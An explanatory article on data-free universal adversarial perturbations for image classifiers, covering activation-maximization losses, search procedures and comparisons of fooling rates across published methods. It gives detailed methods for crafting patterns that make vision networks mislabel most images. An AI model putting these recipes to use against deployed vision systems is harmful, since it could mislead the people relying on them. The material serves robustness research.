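# Data-free universal perturbations made by maximizing the internal activations of vision networks

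## What is a universal perturbation, and what does "data-free" mean?

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. Researchers had known since 2013 that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a neural network mislabel it, but they computed each change for one particular photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can make a network mislabel most photographs, though finding the pattern required thousands of images. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) built such patterns using only the trained network, with no images in the search. Patterns made this way are called "data-free".

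### The networks

The classifiers are convolutional networks trained to name the main object in a photograph. A digital colour photograph is three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one grid each for red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. Each filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at every position. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. A function called a ReLU, max(x, 0), then replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, which measures how strongly the filter responded at that position.

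The second layer does the same thing, except that its filters slide over the first layer's activations instead of over pixels. Later layers work the same way, and between some of them a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The final few layers form the classifier, which turns the preceding layer's activations into a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Zeiler and Fergus's own network takes an image 224 pixels square, applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer, and passes the result through four more convolutional layers before the classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which most work on universal perturbations also uses.

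Training sets the filters' weights, so one has to examine the trained network to find out what each filter responds to. Zeiler and Fergus took a filter's nine strongest responses across ImageNet's validation images and projected each one back to the pixels that caused it. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and those in the third to textures, such as mesh or printed text. The fourth layer had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for entire objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports a similar progression in GoogLeNet, a later and deeper network, from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Layers near the input are called "shallow" and layers near the output "deep".

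### Budget, fooling rate, source and target

A perturbation is a grid of small positive and negative numbers, the same size as the image, which one adds to the image pixel by pixel. The budget is the largest change allowed to any single value, and in this literature it is nearly always 10. A pixel with a red value of 120 can therefore end up between 110 and 130. Papers write this condition as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10, where δ is the perturbation, or as 10/255 when they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Mopuri and Garg point out that the span from −10 to +10 covers less than 8% of the range available to the image. For comparison, the brightest value in an average ImageNet photograph is about 250, according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. At this strength the perturbation is very hard to see in the perturbed image. Perturbations look vivid in published figures only because the researchers stretch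 the contrast first.

The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added:

fooling rate = P( k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) )

Here x is an image drawn at random and k(x) is the label that the network gives it. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if a network mistakes a husky for a wolf and the perturbation changes the label to "husky", that image counts as fooled. The fooling rate therefore measures how often the perturbation changes the network's label, which is not quite the same as how many errors it causes.

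The fooling rate also has a floor above zero, because some images sit so close to the border between two labels that almost any disturbance changes their label. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured that floor by adding random noise with a budget of 10, which changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of labels, depending on the network. An attack with a fooling rate of 40% therefore changes more than three times as many labels as noise of the same budget.

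The source network, which many papers call the "surrogate", is the network used to compute the perturbation, and the target network is the one that receives the perturbed images. A test is white-box when these are the same network and a transfer test when they differ. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-19, a network with 19 layers of weights. It changed 77.8% of the labels VGG-19 assigned, and more than 53% of the labels assigned by each of five other networks that weren't used to make it. Papers often call a transfer test "black-box", but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use that term for an attacker who can observe only a network's outputs.

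### The search that needs images

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is easiest to understand geometrically. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. Changing an image's label means moving its point across a boundary.

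The search starts from a blank pattern, v = 0, and a set of training images. It takes the first image, adds v and checks the label. If the label has already changed, the search moves on to the next image. If it has not, the search computes the smallest extra push that would carry the image over the nearest boundary,

Δv = the shortest r for which k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x),

and adds that push to v. The new v may exceed the budget, in which case the search replaces it with the closest pattern that stays within it. With a limit on each pixel, this just means clipping every value to the range from −10 to +10. Then comes the next image. The search makes several passes through the whole set and stops once v changes the label on a large enough share of it.

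With 10,000 training images, the procedure found patterns that changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, none of which the search had used. It did so even though each push is calculated for a single image and the clipping can undo part of it. The results cover six networks, from small early ones such as CaffeNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152. Each network also has more than one such pattern. Shuffling the order of the images produced a different perturbation each time, and any two of these had a normalized inner product of at most 0.1, so they were close to perpendicular.

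Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this success to a regularity in the boundaries. For many validation images, they computed the shortest push across the boundary, which is always perpendicular to the boundary at the point of crossing. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a collection of vectors, showed that these pushes lie mostly in a small part of the space, whereas unrelated boundaries would have produced pushes in all directions. They then drew a random vector from the span of the 100 leading directions and added it to new images. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with about 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the whole space. Directions that push one image across a boundary therefore tend to work on others too, and the search only needs to find a good one among them.

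This procedure uses images at every step. The search computes the direction from each photograph to the nearest boundary, and it stops once the labels of enough photographs have changed. A small set can still work. With 500 images, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, the pattern changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels, compared with 78.9% with 10,000 images. The kind of image matters as well. Mopuri and Garg ran the same search on the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet with photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and the resulting pattern changed only 28.17% of labels on ImageNet images. The swap made much less difference for CaffeNet, where the pattern still changed 73.09% of labels.

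### A pattern made from the network alone

Mopuri and Garg made a perturbation without using photographs, labels or decision boundaries. They started with random noise within the budget and fed it to a trained network as the only input. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they repeatedly adjusted the noise to increase the activations in all the convolutional layers together. This is a form of activation maximization, which uses gradient ascent to change an input until chosen activations rise. The resulting perturbation changed 80.92% of CaffeNet's predicted labels on the ImageNet validation images. On VGG-16, a deeper network, the rate was 47.10%, more than five times the rate for random noise.

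This result is puzzling for two reasons. First, exciting a network's layers doesn't necessarily change its answer. A pattern could raise activations everywhere and leave the ranking of the classes unchanged, and the search wouldn't penalize this because it never uses the classifier's output. Second, the search tunes the pattern alone, with no input value larger than 10, but the test adds the pattern to a photograph with values up to 255. One might expect the photograph to overwhelm the pattern's effect.

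The pattern's effectiveness on photographs must come almost entirely from the network's weights, because almost nothing else went into making it. Mopuri and Garg did use a held-out set of 1,000 images to choose which version of the pattern to save, but not to guide the search itself. The patterns are therefore of interest beyond security, because they carry information about what the network's filters respond to. The fooling rate roughly measures how much that information bears on real images.

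### Three degrees of "data-free"

Researchers define "data-free" differently. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), calls a technique data-independent if it uses no images from the target's training distribution. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, by Lee, Song and Son (2025), is stricter and rules out any prior knowledge of the target's dataset. In practice, the methods differ in what they feed the network while searching for a perturbation, and there are three main choices.

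*Fast Feature Fool* gives the network **the perturbation alone** as input during the search. This is the cleanest arrangement for studying the network, because the experimenter supplies no information about what photographs look like. It is also the least realistic, because the inputs in the search and the test differ in scale.

**Noise in the range of real images.** Mopuri and colleagues addressed the mismatch by adding the pattern to Gaussian noise whose mean equals that of the training images and whose spread puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. The noise stands in for the missing photograph, so the search has to find a pattern that still raises activations when a much stronger signal is present. They call this the range prior, and on VGG-16 it raised the fooling rate from 45.47% to 63.08%. The noise contains no edges, surfaces or objects, and they still describe the method as data-free.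 That seems fair, although the mean comes from the training data and can't necessarily be obtained from the network alone.

**Artificial images.** Here the stand-in for real images has some structure. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, used random jigsaws of coloured patches, designed to be locally smooth, like natural photographs, and to mix coarse and fine patterns for variety. Averaged over five networks, jigsaws of varying fineness gave a fooling rate of 84.08%, compared with 67.9% for Gaussian noise and 62.1% for images of one flat colour. Their search drives the network's output for the perturbed image away from its output for the clean one, rather than maximizing activations. The comparison therefore shows that structure in the stand-in helps that kind of search, but not how much it helps a search that maximizes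 activations. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, later used both Gaussian noise and jigsaws in a search that works on activations, starting with simple artificial images and moving to more complex ones. Lee and colleagues make their artificial images from the perturbation itself. They add noise to the unfinished pattern, cut out random pieces and enlarge each piece to full size.

Zhang and colleagues call their jigsaw method "strictly data-free", and it uses no photographs. But a person who knows what photographs look like chose the jigsaws' smoothness and mixture of scales. A high fooling rate from a perturbation made with jigsaws is therefore weaker evidence about what the network's weights alone contain than the same rate from a perturbation found without them.

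*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) uses the term even more loosely. Its table of data-free results includes a method that uses images from COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The method is data-free only in the sense that the network was not trained on those photographs. It does not meet the stricter standard, which requires computing the pattern from the trained network without real images.

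## How is a perturbation computed by maximizing activations?

To excite a whole network, a search needs a single number that rises when the layers respond more strongly. Each convolutional layer produces thousands of activations, so that number has to summarize every layer and then combine the summaries. Mopuri and Garg took the mean activation of each layer and multiplied the means together. Optimization software usually minimizes a quantity, called the "loss", so they took the logarithm of the product and put a minus sign in front:

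L(δ) = −log( m₁(δ) × m₂(δ) × … × m_K(δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

Here mᵢ(δ) is the mean activation in layer i when the network receives only the perturbation δ, and K is the number of layers in the loss. These are activations after the ReLU, so mᵢ(δ) cannot be negative.

In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues replaced the mean with the activation norm:

L(δ) = −log( ‖a₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖a₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(δ)‖₂ ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

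In this version, aᵢ(δ) is the list of all activations in layer i, and ‖aᵢ‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Neither formula uses labels or class probabilities, so Mopuri and colleagues could apply their loss unchanged to networks that label every pixel of a picture or estimate how far away each part of a scene is.

The logarithm is used to avoid a numerical problem. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and multiplying 13 small numbers can give a result too close to zero to compute with reliably. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which pattern is best, because the logarithm rises whenever the product rises.

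### Why the layers are multiplied

Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the layers' responses gave stronger perturbations than the other combinations they tried, including the sum, though they don't report fooling rates for the alternatives. They argue that the product works better because it forces the activations to rise in every layer.

Maximizing the sum of the layers' norms can favor a different pattern than maximizing their product. Suppose a network has two layers, and one pattern produces norms of 10 and 0.1 while another produces 4 and 2. A search that maximized the sum would choose the first pattern, 10.1 against 6, even though the second layer barely responds to it. A search that maximized the product would choose the second pattern, 8 against 1.

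The gradient shows how this preference works during the search. Write Nᵢ for the norm (or the mean) of layer i. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss becomes

L(δ) = −( log N₁ + log N₂ + … + log N_K )

Later papers, such as that of Lee and colleagues, write the loss directly in this form. The gradient of L is a list with one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Since the derivative of log N is the derivative of N divided by N,

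∇L(δ) = −( ∇N₁/N₁ + ∇N₂/N₂ + … + ∇N_K/N_K )

Each layer's gradient is divided by that layer's current norm. If one layer's norm is 10 and another's is 0.1, a given increase in the smaller norm lowers the loss 100 times as much as the same increase in the larger one. With a plain sum of the norms, the two increases would lower the loss equally.

The loss depends on the relative growth of each layer's norm. Doubling a layer's norm lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.69, whether the norm goes from 10 to 20 or from 0.1 to 0.2. A layer therefore can't dominate the search just because its activations are naturally large, and its influence on the next step shrinks as its norm grows. Layers still differ in how easily they can be excited, and one whose norm can grow a hundredfold can lower the loss more than one whose norm can only double.

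### Mean or norm?

For the same total activation in a layer, the mean is unchanged but the norm is larger when the activation is concentrated in fewer units. In a layer with four units, if each has an activation of 1, the mean is 1 and the norm is 2. If one unit has an activation of 4 and the others have 0, the mean is still 1 but the norm is 4.

The gradients differ in the same way. For the mean of a layer with n units,

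∇mᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ ∇aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j, so every active unit has the same weight. For the norm,

∇Nᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ∇aᵢⱼ

and each unit's weight is proportional to its current activation. A search with the norm puts most of its effort into units that already respond strongly.

Mopuri and colleagues compared the two by running the same improved search with each. In this test they gave the search real training images, adding the perturbation to the images and maximizing the activations that resulted. The norm gave the higher fooling rate on all three networks:

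| Source network | Mean activation | Activation norm | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 88.35% | 91.54% | 3.19 |
| VGG-16 | 72.68% | 77.77% | 5.09 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.43% | 66.68% | 1.25 |

The average gain is about 3 percentage points. Mopuri and colleagues don't explain it, but pooling may be part of the reason. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, so increasing that activation affects the next layer, while increasing a smaller one may have no effect.

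The advantage is less clear without images. When the perturbation was the only input, the 2018 method reached 84.88% on CaffeNet, compared with 80.92% for *Fast Feature Fool*, but it did worse on VGG-16 (45.47% against 47.10%) and VGG-19 (40.68% against 43.62%). These comparisons also reflect a change in the search procedure and don't isolate the effect of the norm, so the evidence that the norm is better comes from searches with real images.

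Neither loss provides a gradient for switching on an inactive ReLU unit. When the weighted sum going into a unit is below zero, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in the input leaves it at zero, so the unit's gradient is also zero. The unit becomes active only if changes that increase other units' activations happen to push its sum above zero. Liu and colleagues later addressed this by maximizing the ratio of positive to negative activations.

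### The search, step by step

The search starts from a pattern in which every value is drawn at random between −10 and +10. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Feed the pattern to the trained network, record the activations and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Adjust the pattern in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the network's weights frozen.
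4. Clip any value that has gone beyond −10 or +10 back to the limit.
5. If too many values are stuck at the limit, halve the whole pattern.
6. Every few hundred steps, test the pattern on a set of photographs, and stop when the fooling rate no longer improves.

Steps 1 to 3 work like ordinary training, except that training changes the weights and keeps the images fixed. Both the 2017 and the 2018 method make the adjustments with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.1. Adam divides the gradient for each pixel value by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about 0.1 per step, however large or small the gradient is, and can go from zero to the limit in about 100 steps.

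A stronger input generally produces stronger activations, so the gradient tends to push the pattern's values outwards quickly until they reach the limit. After that, step 3 moves a value past 10 and step 4 moves it back. Mopuri and colleagues note that updates become futile once the pattern has saturated like this.

The remedy is to divide every value by two, which shrinks the pattern to the range from −5 to +5. The arrangement of light, dark and colour stays the same, but every value can now move in both directions, so the next updates can change the pattern again. Halving weakens the pattern's effect on the network until later updates build it back up.

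In 2017 Mopuri and Garg halved the pattern every 300 steps, an interval they chose by experiment. In 2018 Mopuri and colleagues criticized this schedule as blind. Late in a search the pattern may need more than 300 steps to fill its range again, and halving it too early loses progress. They therefore tracked the proportion of values at the limit, which climbs quickly at first and then levels off as the pattern saturates. When this proportion grew by less than 0.00001 in one step, they halved the pattern. An image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 colour values, so the threshold corresponds to fewer than two new values reaching the limit. They reported that this rule consistently improved the results.

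The loss in activation maximization has no target value, unlike a classification loss, which would reach its minimum of zero if the network gave every correct label a probability of 1. In a network built from filters, ReLUs and pooling, doubling the input roughly doubles the activations in every layer. For VGG-16, each doubling would lower the loss by 13 × log 2, or about 9, so the loss could keep falling forever without a limit on the perturbation's size.

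The budget stops any value from going past 10, so the activations can't grow indefinitely. But no one knows in advance the lowest possible loss for a given network. A gradient search may also settle on a pattern that is better than all small variations of itself but still far from the best one available. The starting point makes some difference. When Mopuri and Garg replaced the random start with a finished perturbation from VGG-F, a smaller network, and continued the search on three deeper ones, the fooling rate rose by 2.49 percentage points on GoogLeNet, 2.37 on VGG-16 and 2.25 on VGG-19.

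**Stopping.** A low loss means that the layers are highly active, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's answers change. Mopuri and Garg ended the search when the loss levelled off or when the fooling rate on their held-out images peaked. Mopuri and colleagues used the fooling rate to decide when to stop, and measured it on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a different collection from the one used to train the networks. Measuring the fooling rate doesn't require correct ImageNet labels for the photographs. For the pixel-labelling networks, which were trained on Pascal VOC, they used ImageNet photographs instead.

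They ran this check every 200 steps if the pattern had saturated and every 400 if it had not. This schedule is sensible because a recently halved pattern is below full strength and would score poorly. Once the fooling rate stopped improving, they kept the best of the recent patterns. Liu and colleagues use much the same loop, with a maximum of 10,000 steps, and so do Lee and colleagues.

Mopuri and Garg's whole search took 54 seconds for CaffeNet and 128 seconds for GoogLeNet on one graphics card. The boundary-based search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which used 10,000 images, took almost an hour for CaffeNet and almost four hours for GoogLeNet.

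### Which layers go into the loss?

In a simple network such as CaffeNet or VGG-16, the loss includes every convolutional layer but not the fully connected layers at the end. The usual reasoning is that the convolutional layers extract information from the image and the fully connected layers only sort it into classes. Mopuri and colleagues also found in experiments that using only the convolutional layers worked better than using all the layers.

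GoogLeNet is built largely from Inception blocks, which apply filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the results in a "concat" layer. Mopuri and Garg maximized the activations of each concat layer and of the convolutional layers outside the blocks. They reasoned that a concat layer contains the outputs of the convolutions feeding into it, so raising its activations raises theirs too.

ResNet-152 consists mainly of residual blocks. Each block passes its input through a few convolutional layers and then adds the input to the result. Mopuri and colleagues used only the last layer of each residual block, along with any convolutional layers outside the blocks. This reduces the number of terms in the loss from 151 to 51 for ResNet-152. It gave about the same fooling rate as including all the layers inside the blocks and required less computation.

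Counting an entire block as one term affects the balance that the product provides. Dividing by the norm equalizes the terms of the loss, but all the filters in an Inception block share a single norm, so filters of one size can still dominate if their activations are much larger than the rest. Liu and colleagues changed the balance more drastically by dropping deep layers from the loss.

### Adding noise to the input

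When the network receives only the pattern during the search, its input is much fainter than in the test, where a photograph is also present. This matters because a ReLU passes gradient only through active units, and a photograph activates many units that the faint pattern alone would leave inactive, while deactivating others. The gradient computed from the pattern alone therefore shows how to excite the units active for that pattern, which may differ from those active when a photograph is present.

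The range prior brings the search closer to the test. Mopuri and colleagues add the perturbation to a noise image d and maximize the activations for the sum:

L(δ) = −Σ_d log( ‖a₁(d + δ)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(d + δ)‖₂ )

If the noise had a mean halfway between 0 and 255, a standard deviation of about 39 would keep 99.9% of its values in that range. The noise therefore typically varies by several times the largest change the perturbation can make. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the search still adjusts only δ, clips it to the budget and halves it when it saturates.

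With noise in the input, making δ stronger no longer doubles every layer's norm, because most of the signal comes from d. The pattern has to raise the activations further when the units are already responding to d. Because the objective sums over d, the pattern also has to work for many different noise images. To produce these images, Mopuri and colleagues generate one noise image at twice the normal size, cut random pieces from it, and blur or rotate some of them. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, as they are in photographs.

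Noise helps this search because the loss depends only on how high the activations are. Mopuri and colleagues ran the boundary-based search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the same kind of noise, with GoogLeNet as the source network. The resulting perturbation changed 10.56% of labels on real images, about the same as random noise, while activation maximization with the range prior reached 71.44%. This is probably because the boundary-based search finds a perturbation that changes the labels the network gives to noise, and the decision boundaries around noise are largely unrelated to those around photographs.

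### From noise to jigsaws

Gaussian noise has the brightness range of a photograph but little of its structure. The jigsaws of Zhang and colleagues supply some of that structure. In their tests, which used an output-based loss, fixing the size of the patches instead of varying it lowered the average fooling rate by almost 5 percentage points, to 79.4%. The benefit over noise also varied greatly between networks. Replacing Gaussian noise with varied jigsaws raised the rate from 48.7% to 87.6% on GoogLeNet, but only from 89.5% to 91.1% on AlexNet, a small early network.

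When Liu and colleagues brought jigsaws into activation maximization, they smoothed the edges between patches to make them look more like real images. They start with simple images because, they argue, the search has difficulty converging if it meets complex ones at the beginning. Machine-learning researchers call such a progression from easy to hard examples a curriculum. In *Supplementary Material for “TRM-UAP”*, they define the schedule for Gaussian noise as

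σ = σ₀ + γ × ⌊t/t₀⌋

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, t is the number of steps so far, and the brackets mean rounding down. The noise keeps its initial strength σ₀ for t₀ steps and then grows by γ every t₀ steps. Their example images start at a standard deviation of 10, which is almost flat grey, and go up to 110, which is violent speckle. Jigsaws follow the same kind of schedule, except that the quantity that grows is the frequency, so the patches become smaller and more numerous.

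The early stages of this curriculum resemble the original search, in which the network received only the pattern. As the noise or jigsaw becomes more complex, the pattern has to keep activations high against a busier background. Liu and colleagues choose the settings separately for each source network, so the curriculum requires more tuning than the 2018 method, which used the same settings throughout.

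*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also uses artificial images, either noise or jigsaws, to make a pattern that protects pictures from AI editing. Its loss makes the editing model's internal responses match those for a chosen target image, rather than maximizing activations.

A fooling rate depends on the whole procedure, including the inputs and the particular trained network, so it can't be attributed to the loss alone. Mopuri and colleagues had reported a fooling rate of 63.08% on VGG-16 with the range prior. When Liu and colleagues reran the 2018 method in a set-up matched to their own, the rate was 90.01%. On GoogLeNet, it fell from 71.44% to 45.87%. The artificial images may account for part of these differences, but Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the method in different software, and the figures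 don't show how much each change contributed.

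## How often do these perturbations change a network's answer?

The best data-free perturbations change about nine in ten of the labels their source network assigns, while random noise with the same budget changes about one in ten. Both figures are averages over five networks, tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a budget of 10. Most work uses this test, so the published white-box rates fit into one table.

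GD-UAP (Mopuri and colleagues, 2018), TRM-UAP (Liu and colleagues) and PSP-UAP (Lee and colleagues) all maximize activations, but Cosine-UAP, the jigsaw method of Zhang and colleagues, does not. AT-UAP-U, which Lee and colleagues include in their comparison, applies image-specific attacks to random noise. The last two rows of the table are searches that use photographs: the original boundary-based search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and DM-UAP, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested on the same five networks in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*.

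| Method | Input during the search | CaffeNet or AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no search | 12.90% | 10.29% | 8.62% | 8.40% | 8.99% | 9.84% |
| Fast Feature Fool (2017) | pattern alone | 80.92% | 56.44% | 47.10% | 43.62% | – | – |
| GD-UAP (2018) | pattern alone | 84.88% | 58.62% | 45.47% | 40.68% | 29.78% | 51.89% |
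| GD-UAP (2018) | Gaussian noise | 87.02% | 71.44% | 63.08% | 64.67% | 37.30% | 64.70% |
| Cosine-UAP (2021) | jigsaws | 91.07% | 87.57% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% | 84.06% |
| AT-UAP-U (2022) | random noise | 96.66% | 82.60% | 94.50% | 92.85% | 73.15% | 87.95% |
| TRM-UAP (2023) | noise or jigsaws | 93.53% | 85.32% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 67.46% | 86.39% |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | pieces of the pattern, with noise | 91.77% | 81.43% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 85.65% | 89.95% |
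| Boundary-based search (2016) | photographs | 93.30% | 78.90% | 78.30% | 77.80% | 84.00% | 82.46% |
| DM-UAP (2025) | photographs | 97.19% | 93.28% | 98.43% | 97.81% | 92.90% | 95.92% |

AlexNet and CaffeNet have nearly the same design, so they share a column. Each average is the mean of the rates in its row. For Cosine-UAP this gives 84.06%, but Zhang and colleagues report 84.08%, which is the mean of the rounded rates.

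The early methods worked much better on small networks than on deep ones. With only the pattern as input, GD-UAP changed 84.88% of CaffeNet's labels but 29.78% of ResNet-152's, though the ResNet-152 rate was still about three times the rate for noise. PSP-UAP, which also maximizes activations, changed 85.65% of ResNet-152's labels, so a strong pattern does exist for this very deep network and the earlier search failed to find it.

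These five networks date from 2012 to 2015, and Lee and colleagues also tested two newer ones. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, PSP-UAP changed 86.57% of labels and TRM-UAP 40.71%. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, the two methods changed only 9.54% and 6.73%, about what random noise achieves on the older networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, instead of sliding filters over the image as a convolutional network does. Lee and colleagues suggest that the methods fail on DeiT3 because they were designed for convolutional networks.

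### What do photographs add?

Every data-free method in the table since 2021 has a higher average than the original image-based search, but image-based methods have improved too. While DM-UAP searches for a pattern, it keeps slightly adjusting both the photographs and the network's weights to make the network more confident in its original labels, which makes those labels harder for the pattern to change. DM-UAP averages 95.92%, about 6 points more than PSP-UAP. The gap is 2 points on VGG-16 and 12 on GoogLeNet.

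This comparison mixes the effect of photographs with the effect of a different objective. Running one method with different inputs is more informative. GD-UAP averages 51.89% with the pattern alone, 64.70% with Gaussian noise and 79.01% with training photographs. Cosine-UAP's average rises from 84.06% with jigsaws to 94.20% with photographs. Photographs therefore add 10 to 14 points over the best artificial images tried with each method, but most of the effect is available without them.

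The boundary-based search can do worse with the wrong images than GD-UAP does with none. On GoogLeNet, the boundary-based search changed 28.17% of labels when given photographs of places and 10.56% when given Gaussian noise, while GD-UAP changed 58.62% using the pattern alone. Without images, the boundary-based search failed to converge. Mopuri and colleagues also tried the opposite mismatch, using ImageNet photographs to attack a GoogLeNet trained on Places-205. The boundary-based search changed 52.53% of its labels, compared with 83.37% for GD-UAP with noise.

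Some image-based searches work about as well without photographs from the network's own training set. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran several objectives in the same framework, once with ImageNet photographs and once with photographs from COCO. Averaged over three source networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50), the cosine objective reached 96.11% with ImageNet and 95.56% with COCO, and activation maximization reached 89.97% and 90.02%. But one objective, based on the margin between the original label's score and the next-highest score, fell from 88.25% with ImageNet to 77.50% with COCO. How much the choice of photographs matters therefore depends on what the search optimizes. It may also depend on how much the photographs differ from the training set, since COCO's pictures of everyday objects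 are closer to ImageNet than pictures of rooms and landscapes are.

### A search that does not maximize activations

Cosine-UAP works on the network's scores, or logits, which are the numbers it computes for each class just before converting them into probabilities. If z(x) is the list of scores for a jigsaw x, the search minimizes

L(δ) = cos( z(x), z(x + δ) ) = z(x) · z(x + δ) / ( ‖z(x)‖₂ × ‖z(x + δ)‖₂ )

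averaged over a batch of jigsaws. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The loss requires no labels.

Suppose a network with two classes gives a jigsaw image scores of 3 and 1. If a pattern doubles them to 6 and 2, the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 1. If a pattern changes them to 1 and 3, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the label changes. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor therefore has no effect on Cosine-UAP's objective, whereas activation maximization rewards larger responses in the convolutional layers regardless of how they affect the ranking of the classes. Zhang and colleagues start from a blank pattern and run 1,000 steps, which takes about a minute on one graphics card.

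Its average of 84.06% shows that a data-free search can work without maximizing activations. The input may matter more than the objective. With Gaussian noise, Cosine-UAP averages only about 3 points more than GD-UAP, while switching from noise to jigsaws adds 16. The two methods differ more on individual networks than on average. With noise, Cosine-UAP is 13 points better than GD-UAP on VGG-16 and 23 points worse on GoogLeNet.

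The comparison by Weng and colleagues is cleaner because it used the same photographs and training schedule for both objectives. On VGG-16, activation maximization changed 95.81% of labels, and the cosine objective, which acts directly on the network's output, changed 97.31%. On VGG-19 the rates were 95.63% and 96.27%. Activation maximization did almost as well on these two networks even though it ignores the output. On ResNet-50 it did much worse, changing 78.48% of labels against 94.75% for the cosine objective. Weng and colleagues suspect that ResNet-50's residual connections are the cause.

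PSP-UAP, the leading method in the table, also does more than maximize activations, so its high average can't be credited to activations alone. It compares the class probabilities for each artificial image with and without the pattern, and it is designed to give more weight to images on which the pattern has had little effect.

### How comparable are the figures?

Liu and colleagues got very different rates when they reran GD-UAP, so the table is only a rough guide. On VGG-19 the rate rose from 64.67% to 87.34%. The rerun gave 90.01% on VGG-16 and 45.87% on GoogLeNet, making GoogLeNet 44 points harder to fool, whereas it had been 8 points easier in the original tests. Neither result is a sound basis for ranking VGG-16 and GoogLeNet by vulnerability.

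The rerun also makes the progress since 2018 look smaller. On VGG-16, TRM-UAP is 31 points ahead of the original GD-UAP result but only 4 points ahead of the rerun.

Chance cannot explain differences this large. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of a fooling rate is at most about 0.2 percentage points. Across five runs of TRM-UAP, the standard deviation of the fooling rate was 0.35 points or less on every network. The software and artificial images changed, and the networks may also differ, because two software libraries can supply separately trained versions of "GoogLeNet".

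Image-based results vary in the same way. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the boundary-based search, it changed 55.01% of GoogLeNet's labels and 57.36% of ResNet-152's, compared with 78.90% and 84.00% in the original paper. The average over the five networks fell from 82.46% to 69.36%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues nevertheless use the original rates in their white-box comparison. Activation maximization with photographs changed 77.77% of VGG-16's labels in tests by Mopuri and colleagues and 95.81% in tests by Weng and colleagues. Some methods replicate well. For example, the photograph-based version of AT-UAP came within about 2 points of its published rate on all five networks.

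The tables also contain plain errors. Liu and colleagues give an average of 64.65% for their rerun of GD-UAP, but the five rates beside it average 70.88%, the figure that Lee and colleagues give. The misprint is close to 64.70%, the average of the original rates, and may be left over from an earlier draft. Correcting it reduces TRM-UAP's lead from about 22 points to 15.5. Zhang and colleagues list a rate of 29.78% for Fast Feature Fool on ResNet-152, which is identical to GD-UAP's rate on that network. Mopuri and colleagues report no result for Fast Feature Fool on that network.

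Comparisons are safer when one team ran the methods in the same set-up. Lee and colleagues tested TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP on four more convolutional networks, where TRM-UAP averaged 70.16% and PSP-UAP averaged 79.80%. PSP-UAP's lead ranged from 1 percentage point on Inception-v3 to 17 on MobileNet-v3. However, they had to choose the settings for the rival method, TRM-UAP, themselves.

### Photographs used outside the search

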